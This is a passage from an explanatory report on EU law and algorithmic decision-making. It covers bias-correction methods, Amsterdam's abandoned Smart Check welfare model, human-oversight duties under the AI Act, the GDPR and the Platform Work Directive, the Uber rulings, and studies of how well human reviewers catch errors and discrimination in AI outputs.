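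*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the wider exception in principle. It was written by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. They objected to the Commission's proposal to replace "strictly necessary" with weaker wording, and the final text keeps the strict test. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the exception to cases where the bias could do sufficiently serious harm. The final text specifies the kinds of harm but sets no minimum severity. They also stressed that data protection authorities are primarily responsible for supervising such use of data.

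Even with Article 4a's permission, organisations may lack the data they need. Most banks have never recorded their customers' ethnic origin, and customers may refuse to state it. The ban on sharing prevents an employer from sending its applicants' ethnic data to the company that sold it the CV program. The employer can now test the program itself, but the article expressly does not oblige it to. The duty to delete the data also makes it harder to detect bias that returns after a correction, because the organisation would have to collect the data again.

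### Correcting a model before, during and after training

Developers can correct the data, the training process or the finished model's decisions. *Reweighting* corrects the data by making some past cases count more than others during training. Suppose investigators checked 800 citizens and found problems with 400, and checked 200 non-citizens and found problems with 140. Overall, they found problems in 54% of cases. If citizenship made no difference, 108 of the non-citizens would have problems instead of 140, so the developer gives each of those 140 cases a weight of 108/140, or 0.77. The 60 non-citizens without problems each get a weight of 92/60, or 1.53. The developer does the same for the citizens, and in the weighted data the rate is 54% for both groups. Developers can also correct the data by changing the labels of borderline cases.

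During training, the developer can add a penalty for inequality, so that the algorithm minimises

prediction error + λ × difference between the groups' flag rates

A larger λ gives more weight to equality and less to accuracy.

After training, the bank can set a different threshold for each group. Suppose it lends to men with a default probability of up to 20% and to women with one of up to 24%. A woman at 22% then gets a loan that a man with the same probability is refused. That is less favourable treatment because of sex, so the correction looks like direct discrimination, which the bank can hardly ever justify.

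The bank might argue that it is compensating for past disadvantage. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* compares group thresholds with employment quotas. In *Kalanke* and *Marschall*, the Court of Justice accepted only flexible quotas, not automatic ones. A group threshold resembles an automatic quota because software applies it to every applicant.

Reweighting and training penalties are probably safer, because the finished model applies the same rule to everyone and doesn't need an applicant's sex as an input. They still carry some risk, because the developer adjusted the model with particular groups in mind. The safest corrections are to fix a faulty label, drop an input that the bank cannot justify, or choose, from several equally accurate models, the one with the least unequal outcomes.

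Some correction methods achieve equality by making the favoured group worse off. A bank could equalise refusal rates by refusing more men, without lending to any more women. The Court rejected this approach in *Milkova* and *Cresco*, where it held that the disadvantaged group must receive the advantages that the favoured group already has.

### The cost in accuracy

In the loan example from the start, the bank earns €1,000 on a good loan and loses €4,000 on a failed one. Its expected profit on an applicant with default probability *p* is therefore 1,000 − 5,000*p* euros, which is zero at the 20% threshold. If the bank raises the threshold to 24% for some applicants, the additional borrowers have an average default probability of about 22%, and the bank loses an average of about €100 on each. Raising the threshold to 28% would bring in about twice as many additional borrowers and lose about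 €200 on each, so the total cost would be four times as high. Closing a small gap therefore costs the bank little, but the cost grows much faster than the gap.

*Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, reports on a study that Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020. She compared several fairness algorithms in different applications and found that they did not always work as claimed. How much predictive power was lost by using them depended mainly on the quality of the original dataset.

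Part of the apparent loss of accuracy from correcting bias can also be illusory, because developers measure accuracy against the recorded labels. Amazon developed a program that marked down CVs mentioning a women's chess team or a women's college, because the company had mostly hired men for technical jobs. If the earlier recruiters had overlooked good female candidates, a corrected model would match their decisions less well but might be better at finding good employees. If fewer women had the skills because others had discouraged them from technical careers, the correction could make the model less accurate at finding good employees. The choice of metric also depends on why the labels differ between groups. Demographic parity suits a developer who distrusts the labels or does not want to repeat the injustice behind them, while requiring equal error rates assumes that the labels are correct.

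### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair model for screening welfare applications and gave up after a live trial. The case is unusually well documented because the city disclosed the model and ran journalists' tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the decisions behind them.

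Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

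Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, so people could see how each input affected the score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the flag was sound, another would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

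The city consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte, among others, and they approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

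The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The table shows how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch citizens.

| Metric | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | FP / all | 13.7% | 17.7% |
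| False discovery rate (1 − PPV) | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the metrics show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the fourth shows a bias against Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more often wrong. The percentages imply different base rates, about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so by Chouldechova's formula the two groups cannot be equal on all the metrics at once.

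The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This choice made the problem look smaller. By the false positive share, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse. But among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants.

By the city's metric, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers had roughly the opposite biases, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch citizens more often than others.

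The developers reweighted the training data to correct only the bias by nationality. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same false positive share. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against women with a migration background even if the figures for migrants as a whole looked fair. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

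In the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023 (June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the city's register). The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

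The excess of investigations probably arose because the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Raising the threshold would have fixed the excess. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% difference would amount to 26 people. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 13.

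The evidence has other weaknesses. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the GDPR barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their code to officials and received only totals. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its results differed slightly from those it had published.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, ended the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year of testing but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

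Stopping the pilot did not end the bias, because caseworkers took over the screening again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that the city had gone back to a process with its own biases. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

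## What must the human overseer be able to do?

EU law divides human oversight of high-stakes decisions among three roles. One person makes each decision with the software's advice, like a recruiter who reads a ranked list. Another monitors the whole system and can stop it. A third reviews a decision after the affected person complains. An organisation that fills one role may still lack another that the law requires. For example, a bank whose software refuses loans while an employee monitors the system could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules, but under the GDPR it would still need an exception to Article 22 and usually someone to hear complaints.

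| Role | Law | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Takes each decision | GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception allows automation |
| Takes each decision | Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Restricting, suspending or closing a platform worker's account |
| Monitors the system | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI systems |
| Monitors the system | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Automated management of platform workers |
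| Reviews after a complaint | GDPR, Article 22(3) | Automated decisions that rely on contract or consent |
| Reviews after a complaint | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Partly or fully automated credit assessments |
| Reviews after a complaint | Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decisions that software takes or supports |

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The text in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act lists five things the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

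- *Understand the system's capacities and limits*, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results. A bank employee should know, for example, that the credit model has seen few self-employed applicants, and should notice if refusals suddenly double.
- *Remain aware of automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act considers this especially important for software that advises a human decision-maker.
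- *Interpret the output correctly*, using the available tools. In the loan example, the employee needs to know that 29% is a probability of default and that the bank refuses everyone above 20%.
- *Override the output*, or decide not to use the system in a particular case.
- *Stop the system* with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For benefits software, a safe state would presumably be one in which payments continue while staff process files by hand.

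Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to do these things, but not that they examine every case. One employee could monitor a system that refuses thousands of applicants and never open an applicant's file.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "separately" suggests that the second person must do more than countersign the first person's decision. The system's logs must also identify who checked the match. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where mistakes can be especially serious. No similar two-person rule applies to decisions about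 credit, jobs or benefits.

### The deployer's duty to find the right people

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who understands the credit model still lacks authority if they need a manager's permission to approve a loan, and lacks support if they have no time to read the file.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, which describe the oversight measures, but can otherwise organise its staff as it likes. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance must also describe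 their oversight arrangements in a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the system.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is or how to do the job. Article 26 of the AI Act names the qualities the person needs, but it doesn't limit their workload or protect them from dismissal if they override the system more often than their employer would like. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, similarly finds that both laws neglect the quality of oversight.

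### Why Uber's reviewers were not enough

An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement", according to the EU authorities' guidelines quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. For human involvement to be meaningful, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

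The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test on 4 April 2023 in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software flagged suspicious behaviour, and Uber said its risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and under internal protocols, they had to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

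The court of first instance had accepted this description as "meaningful human intervention" in March 2021, according to the law firm De Clercq. The appeal court disagreed for three of the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber did not show how its employees had influenced the decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side, and it had no examples or figures for cases that Uber had settled after talking to the driver. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown that the manual work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

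The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible. An interview can supply facts that the software lacks, and it leaves evidence, though Article 22 does not require one and a careful employee could assess some cases from documents alone. Uber lost on the other three decisions because a written protocol and two people's agreement did not prove that they had exercised any judgment. The court did not find that the Kraków team had rubber-stamped those decisions.

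In a linked judgment, drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola asked about its fraud probability score, its "earning profile" of each driver and the way it allocated rides. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the court largely granted the requests in the three linked cases. The court also rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

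In August 2026, the Dutch authority imposed a much larger fine of €824,990,000 on Uber. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, says that Uber had, without any human intervention, suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals and plans to appeal. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

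### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

A company that automates a decision needs an exception under Article 22 and must usually let people contest the result. If it can show that a human made the decision, those duties no longer apply. The Amsterdam court's reading also removes the right to an explanation of the logic under Article 15 in such cases. Metikoš criticises that reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was only partly automated.

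This gives the company a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. An expert witness quoted on openparliament.ca, which publishes Canadian parliamentary debates, called this "quasi-automation" and described people looking over a decision for three to five seconds. At five seconds each, one employee could sign about 5,000 decisions in seven hours.

A nominal reviewer makes no legal difference, but a refused applicant sees only an employee's name on a letter and cannot tell how long that employee spent on the file. The three Uber drivers had to appeal to find out that the company could not substantiate its reviews. The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment partly addresses this problem by treating a score as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The Uber fine may even make nominal review more attractive, because it was imposed for the complete absence of human involvement. It will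 deter companies from using nominal reviewers only if authorities also check what the reviewers do.

Dutch public agencies face the same incentive. In October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that agencies may select risky files automatically without a specific law, provided that they have examined the risk of discrimination and that a meaningful human assessment follows. A government letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, adds that the selection may have consequences for people only after that assessment. This condition would have prohibited the tax authorities from stopping childcare benefits before an official had opened the file.

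It also makes the legality of the whole system depend on the quality of the review. In their response, published in Officiële bekendmakingen (the government's official publications), the tax authorities acknowledge the regulator's concern that a meaningful review did not always follow a selection, or that they could not yet demonstrate that it did.

### The right to a human review

Where a contract or consent allows an organisation to automate a decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets the affected person ask for a human review. The organisation normally has a month to respond.

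In the loan example, the reviewer would need to correct the record of the second missed payment and approve the loan. Confirming that the software calculated 29% correctly would not help the woman, because the error was in the data.

The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps such as Uber's, including the self-employed. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The article has no exception for contract or consent, so it covers even a brief suspension for suspected fraud. It does not specify what the human must examine, which could lead to another dispute like the one about the team in Kraków.

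The platform must employ enough people to oversee the effects of its automated decisions, and it must evaluate those effects with workers' representatives at least every two years. The directive requires the overseers to have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job, which Article 26 of the AI Act does not.

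A platform that closes a driver's account must give the driver written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Drivers can discuss decisions with a contact person who knows the facts, and can ask for a review. The platform must answer within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. The correction can therefore be due before the answer. If a driver asks for a review 10 days after the decision, the correction is due by day 14 but the answer only by day 24.

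### When a person cannot review the system

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the Court of Justice limited the kind of software that authorities may use, partly because people must be able to review its results. The case concerned passenger name records (PNR), the booking data that airlines must send to national authorities. The authorities compare them with databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must then examine each match.

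The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that it might be impossible to work out why such a program had flagged a passenger. The official then couldn't review the match properly, and the passenger might be unable to challenge it in court. In 2018 and 2019, human review showed that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks had been flagged wrongly. The Court also required the authorities to give their officials clear and objective criteria for the review.

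The judgment interprets one directive and does not ban machine learning in lending or recruitment. A bank that trains a model, tests it and then leaves the weights unchanged does not let the software change its own criteria. But the Court's concern about opacity applies just as much to a fixed neural network. If a bank employee cannot find out why the network rejected an application, they can decide it afresh but cannot check the reasons for the rejection.

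### A caseworker with 80 files a day

Suppose software at a benefits agency flags 80 files a day for one caseworker, who must clear each file or stop the benefit. In an eight-hour day, she has six minutes per file, or five minutes and 15 seconds if breaks and meetings take an hour.

Reading a file takes her four minutes, so 80 files take 320 minutes and leave 100. If she wants to disagree with a flag, she needs another 25 minutes to phone the claimant, check a document and write down her reasons. The number of times she can disagree, *k*, is therefore limited:

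80 × 4 + 25*k* ≤ 420, so *k* ≤ 4

She can overturn at most 5% of the flags, however many are wrong. If half of them are wrong, she would need 1,320 minutes, more than three working days, to deal with one day's files properly, so she could handle only about 25 files a day. The agency might cite her low override rate as proof that the software is accurate, although the rate would mostly reflect her workload.

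More time would not be enough by itself. To disagree with the software, she would also need:

- the documents behind the file, and a way to correct the data. The Dutch authority's paper mentions an algorithm that could mistake a misplaced comma for fraud.
- the reasons for the flag, in terms she can check. A risk score in red mainly tells her to be suspicious.
- facts that the software does not have. In one of the authority's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the worker had been at the dentist.
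- a general understanding of how the model works and where it tends to fail.
- a working procedure for overriding it. Another of the authority's examples is a manager who sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to change it.
- permission to clear a file without risking punishment or missing a target.
- benefit payments that continue until she has decided.

The agency could also require equally thorough checks and written reasons whether the overseer stops a benefit or continues it. This would remove her incentive to agree with the software, because agreeing currently saves her 25 minutes.

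From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from doing so effectively. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* takes this example from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

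### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025, after the consultation. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes it as a set of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance. The consultation paper suggests having staff decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, so that the organisation can compare the two. It also suggests adding randomly chosen files to the flagged ones. Caseworkers could then no longer assume that every file was suspicious, but they would have to examine people nobody suspected, which takes time and can burden those people. If no one person understands both benefits law and the model, a team can share the work.

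Fox Rothschild (2025) summarises the conditions for effective human oversight in the EDPS's September 2025 report. They include access to all the information needed to evaluate a decision and freedom to intervene without fear of repercussions. The EDPS's May 2026 checklist calls for oversight that is proportionate to the risk and properly documented, with more formal and fail-safe procedures where the risk to people is high (EDPS, 2026). The checklist addresses only EU bodies, but the law firm DLA Piper recommends it to companies too.

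This guidance makes the general wording of Articles 22 and 26 more concrete, but it does not bind courts. Draft European standards are meant to make Article 14 more concrete for providers. The caseworker's main problem is time. The Dutch authority says that less time makes a review less meaningful, but it declines to set a minimum because the right amount depends on the decision. That is reasonable, since a duplicate claim takes less time to check than a fraud allegation. An authority could still ask the agency how many files each caseworker handles, how long it takes to disagree and how many disagreements a caseworker has time for in a day.

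## Does human oversight catch wrong and unfair outputs?

Human reviewers catch some of the software's mistakes, but they also overturn correct outputs. People with AI advice usually decide better than people without it, but when the software is more accurate than the person, the pair tends to do worse than the software alone. There is less evidence on discrimination, and it is discouraging. In a large European experiment, a discriminatory program influenced the choices of lending and hiring professionals, and those who used a fair program kept some of their own biases.

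### When a reviewer improves the result

When the output is a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer improves accuracy only by reversing more wrong outputs than right ones. This is hard when the software is accurate, because most outputs are already right.

Suppose a bank's software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right. The table compares two reviewers who check all of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden, of 100 | Right outputs overridden, of 900 | Final accuracy |
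|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Overrides freely | 60 | 90 | 87.0% |
| Overrides cautiously | 40 | 18 | 92.2% |

The first reviewer overrides 60 of the 100 wrong outputs and only 10% of the 900 right ones. She still lowers accuracy by three percentage points, because that 10% amounts to 90 right outputs. The second reviewer misses more errors but raises accuracy.

If the software is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer overrides a share *w* of its wrong outputs and *r* of its right ones, then

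final accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

Human review makes decisions more accurate only if *w* / *r* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of the software's outputs that are right, *w* is the reviewer's chance of overriding a wrong output, and *r* is the chance of overriding a right one. If the software is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to do so.

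When the software is poor, reviewers can much more easily correct more errors than they introduce. Most automated flags in the EU's screening of airline passengers were wrong, so even an official who cleared flagged passengers at random would have removed more wrong flags than right ones.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If wrongly stopping a benefit can make a family lose its home, while wrongly paying one costs the agency a few hundred euros, a reviewer who prevents wrongful stops may be worth having even if the total number of mistakes rises. The agency should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately.

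Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical case studies and found what they call a "dominance trap". When the software performs much better than doctors, they can become less likely to correct it, so the pair does not outperform the software alone. The pair could still outperform both, even with some automation bias, if the doctor and the software tended to make mistakes on different cases.

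### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

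When people were better than the AI alone, people and AI working together outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. This is awkward for human oversight, because organisations often buy software they expect to outperform their staff.

Two of the experiments used the same set-up and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That was four percentage points below the AI alone, so they overruled its correct answers more often than they corrected its mistakes. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

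The same team has since built a version that AI agents run and update. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI outperformed people alone, this time by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so some of the underlying data may be wrong. The 2024 analysis is more relevant to credit scoring because it mostly covers older kinds of AI, while the new one is more relevant to language models that screen CVs.

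The right comparison depends on the purpose of the oversight. If the law requires a person to decide anyway, the bank needs to know whether its staff decide better with the software than without it, and they usually do. If the person is there to catch the software's errors, the bank must compare staff using the software with the software alone, and the staff often do worse.

### Professionals at work

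Many laboratory experiments use online volunteers who have little at stake. Most evidence on professionals comes from medicine, usually from written cases or stored images.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

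Harm was much rarer in a randomised trial of software for lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists were misled into adopting a wrong output in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%). But the software was wrong in only 120 readings, so about one in ten of its wrong outputs misled a pathologist. The overall rate was low mostly because the software was accurate, and it would rise if the software got worse.

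Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

Trials with language models show both problems. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but they did not automatically outperform the AI alone. Another study with physicians reports both effects in its title, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

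Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied real decisions by American judges who used an algorithm's recommendations when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. An average override rate would not show this difference, so a court or agency would need to examine each decision-maker's record of overrides.

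Overrides can also create unequal treatment. Kentucky recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Albright (2019) found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

The evidence is more encouraging from a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the software show wrong risk scores for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff could compare the score with the caller's allegations, which a reviewer who sees only the software's inputs cannot do.

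There is less evidence on hiring. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of recruiters, AI and the two combined.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory program. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany.

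The "applicants" were 528 other people from the two countries, whose behaviour the researchers had already recorded. Each had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They had each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants, with each person's sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how many sums the chosen person had solved or how much that person had repaid. The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups:

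- 460 decided alone.
- 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that did not use sex or nationality.
- 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic the AI used, based on the explanation method LIME.

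Participants hardly followed the AI's advice. Even when it most strongly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one.

| | Lending: average points repaid | Hiring: average sums solved |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Participants with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
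| Participants with the discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Always following the fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Always following the discriminatory AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Participants who decided alone did no better than random selection of applicants, and AI advice did not improve results. Participants' overrides left them with lower earnings than if they had always followed the AI. The gain from following the AI was larger when it was discriminatory, which gave participants a financial reason to accept its discrimination.

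Participants mostly ignored the advice, but it still shifted their choices. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not stop German participants from favouring Germans. The discriminatory AI increased the disadvantage for Italians, but its effect on women is less clear. According to the summary, it introduced a bias against women, but the detailed analysis describes a reduction in the existing bias against men and a reversal among male participants.

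Before choosing, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and both Italians and Germans tended to prefer their own nationality. These preferences influenced choices in all three groups, about equally with and without AI. Removing nationality from the fair AI could not prevent this, because participants still saw it on the screen. An employer could hide such details from the reviewer as well as from the AI.

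Participants also did not seem aware of how they used the advice. Those who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it more often than the others. Participants rated the discriminatory AI as no less fair than the fair one, although the researchers had told them what it did. An organisation will therefore learn little by asking its reviewers whether they check the software critically.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they report that the interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, but the attitude would explain why someone might notice discrimination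 and let it pass.

The experiment is good evidence that simply adding a professional does not remove bias. It is weaker evidence about careful reviews, because participants could not phone an applicant, ask for a document or learn from the results of earlier choices. The tasks also differed from their jobs, and a recruiter who knows what makes a good engineer may not be able to tell who is good at arithmetic.

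### Do explanations make reviewers more accurate?

An explanation could help a reviewer find mistakes, for instance by showing that the software counted two missed payments when there was only one. It could also just make the reviewer more likely to accept the software's output.

The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because studies with explanations may differ in other ways from those without.

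A gain in accuracy over people working alone also doesn't prove that explanations help people spot errors. Suppose software is right 80% of the time, and people accept 70% of its outputs, whether right or wrong. They decide correctly when they accept a right output or reject a wrong one, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. If explanations raise acceptance to 80% for both right and wrong outputs, accuracy rises to 68%, even though people now catch only 20% of the wrong outputs instead of 30%.

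Bansal and colleagues (2021) had online volunteers judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer law school admission test questions, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but made the volunteers more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Faulty AI advice can mislead professionals too. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time without AI. Normal AI advice raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation that highlighted parts of the X-ray. Advice from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. When the advice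 came with explanations that should have revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

Some interfaces are designed to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had online volunteers decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or request it. Compared with simple explanations, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an employer's staff might resist them.

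Asking for a judgement first also lets the organisation see whether the advice improved or worsened the reviewer's answer. It is not a complete remedy, though. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 right answers.

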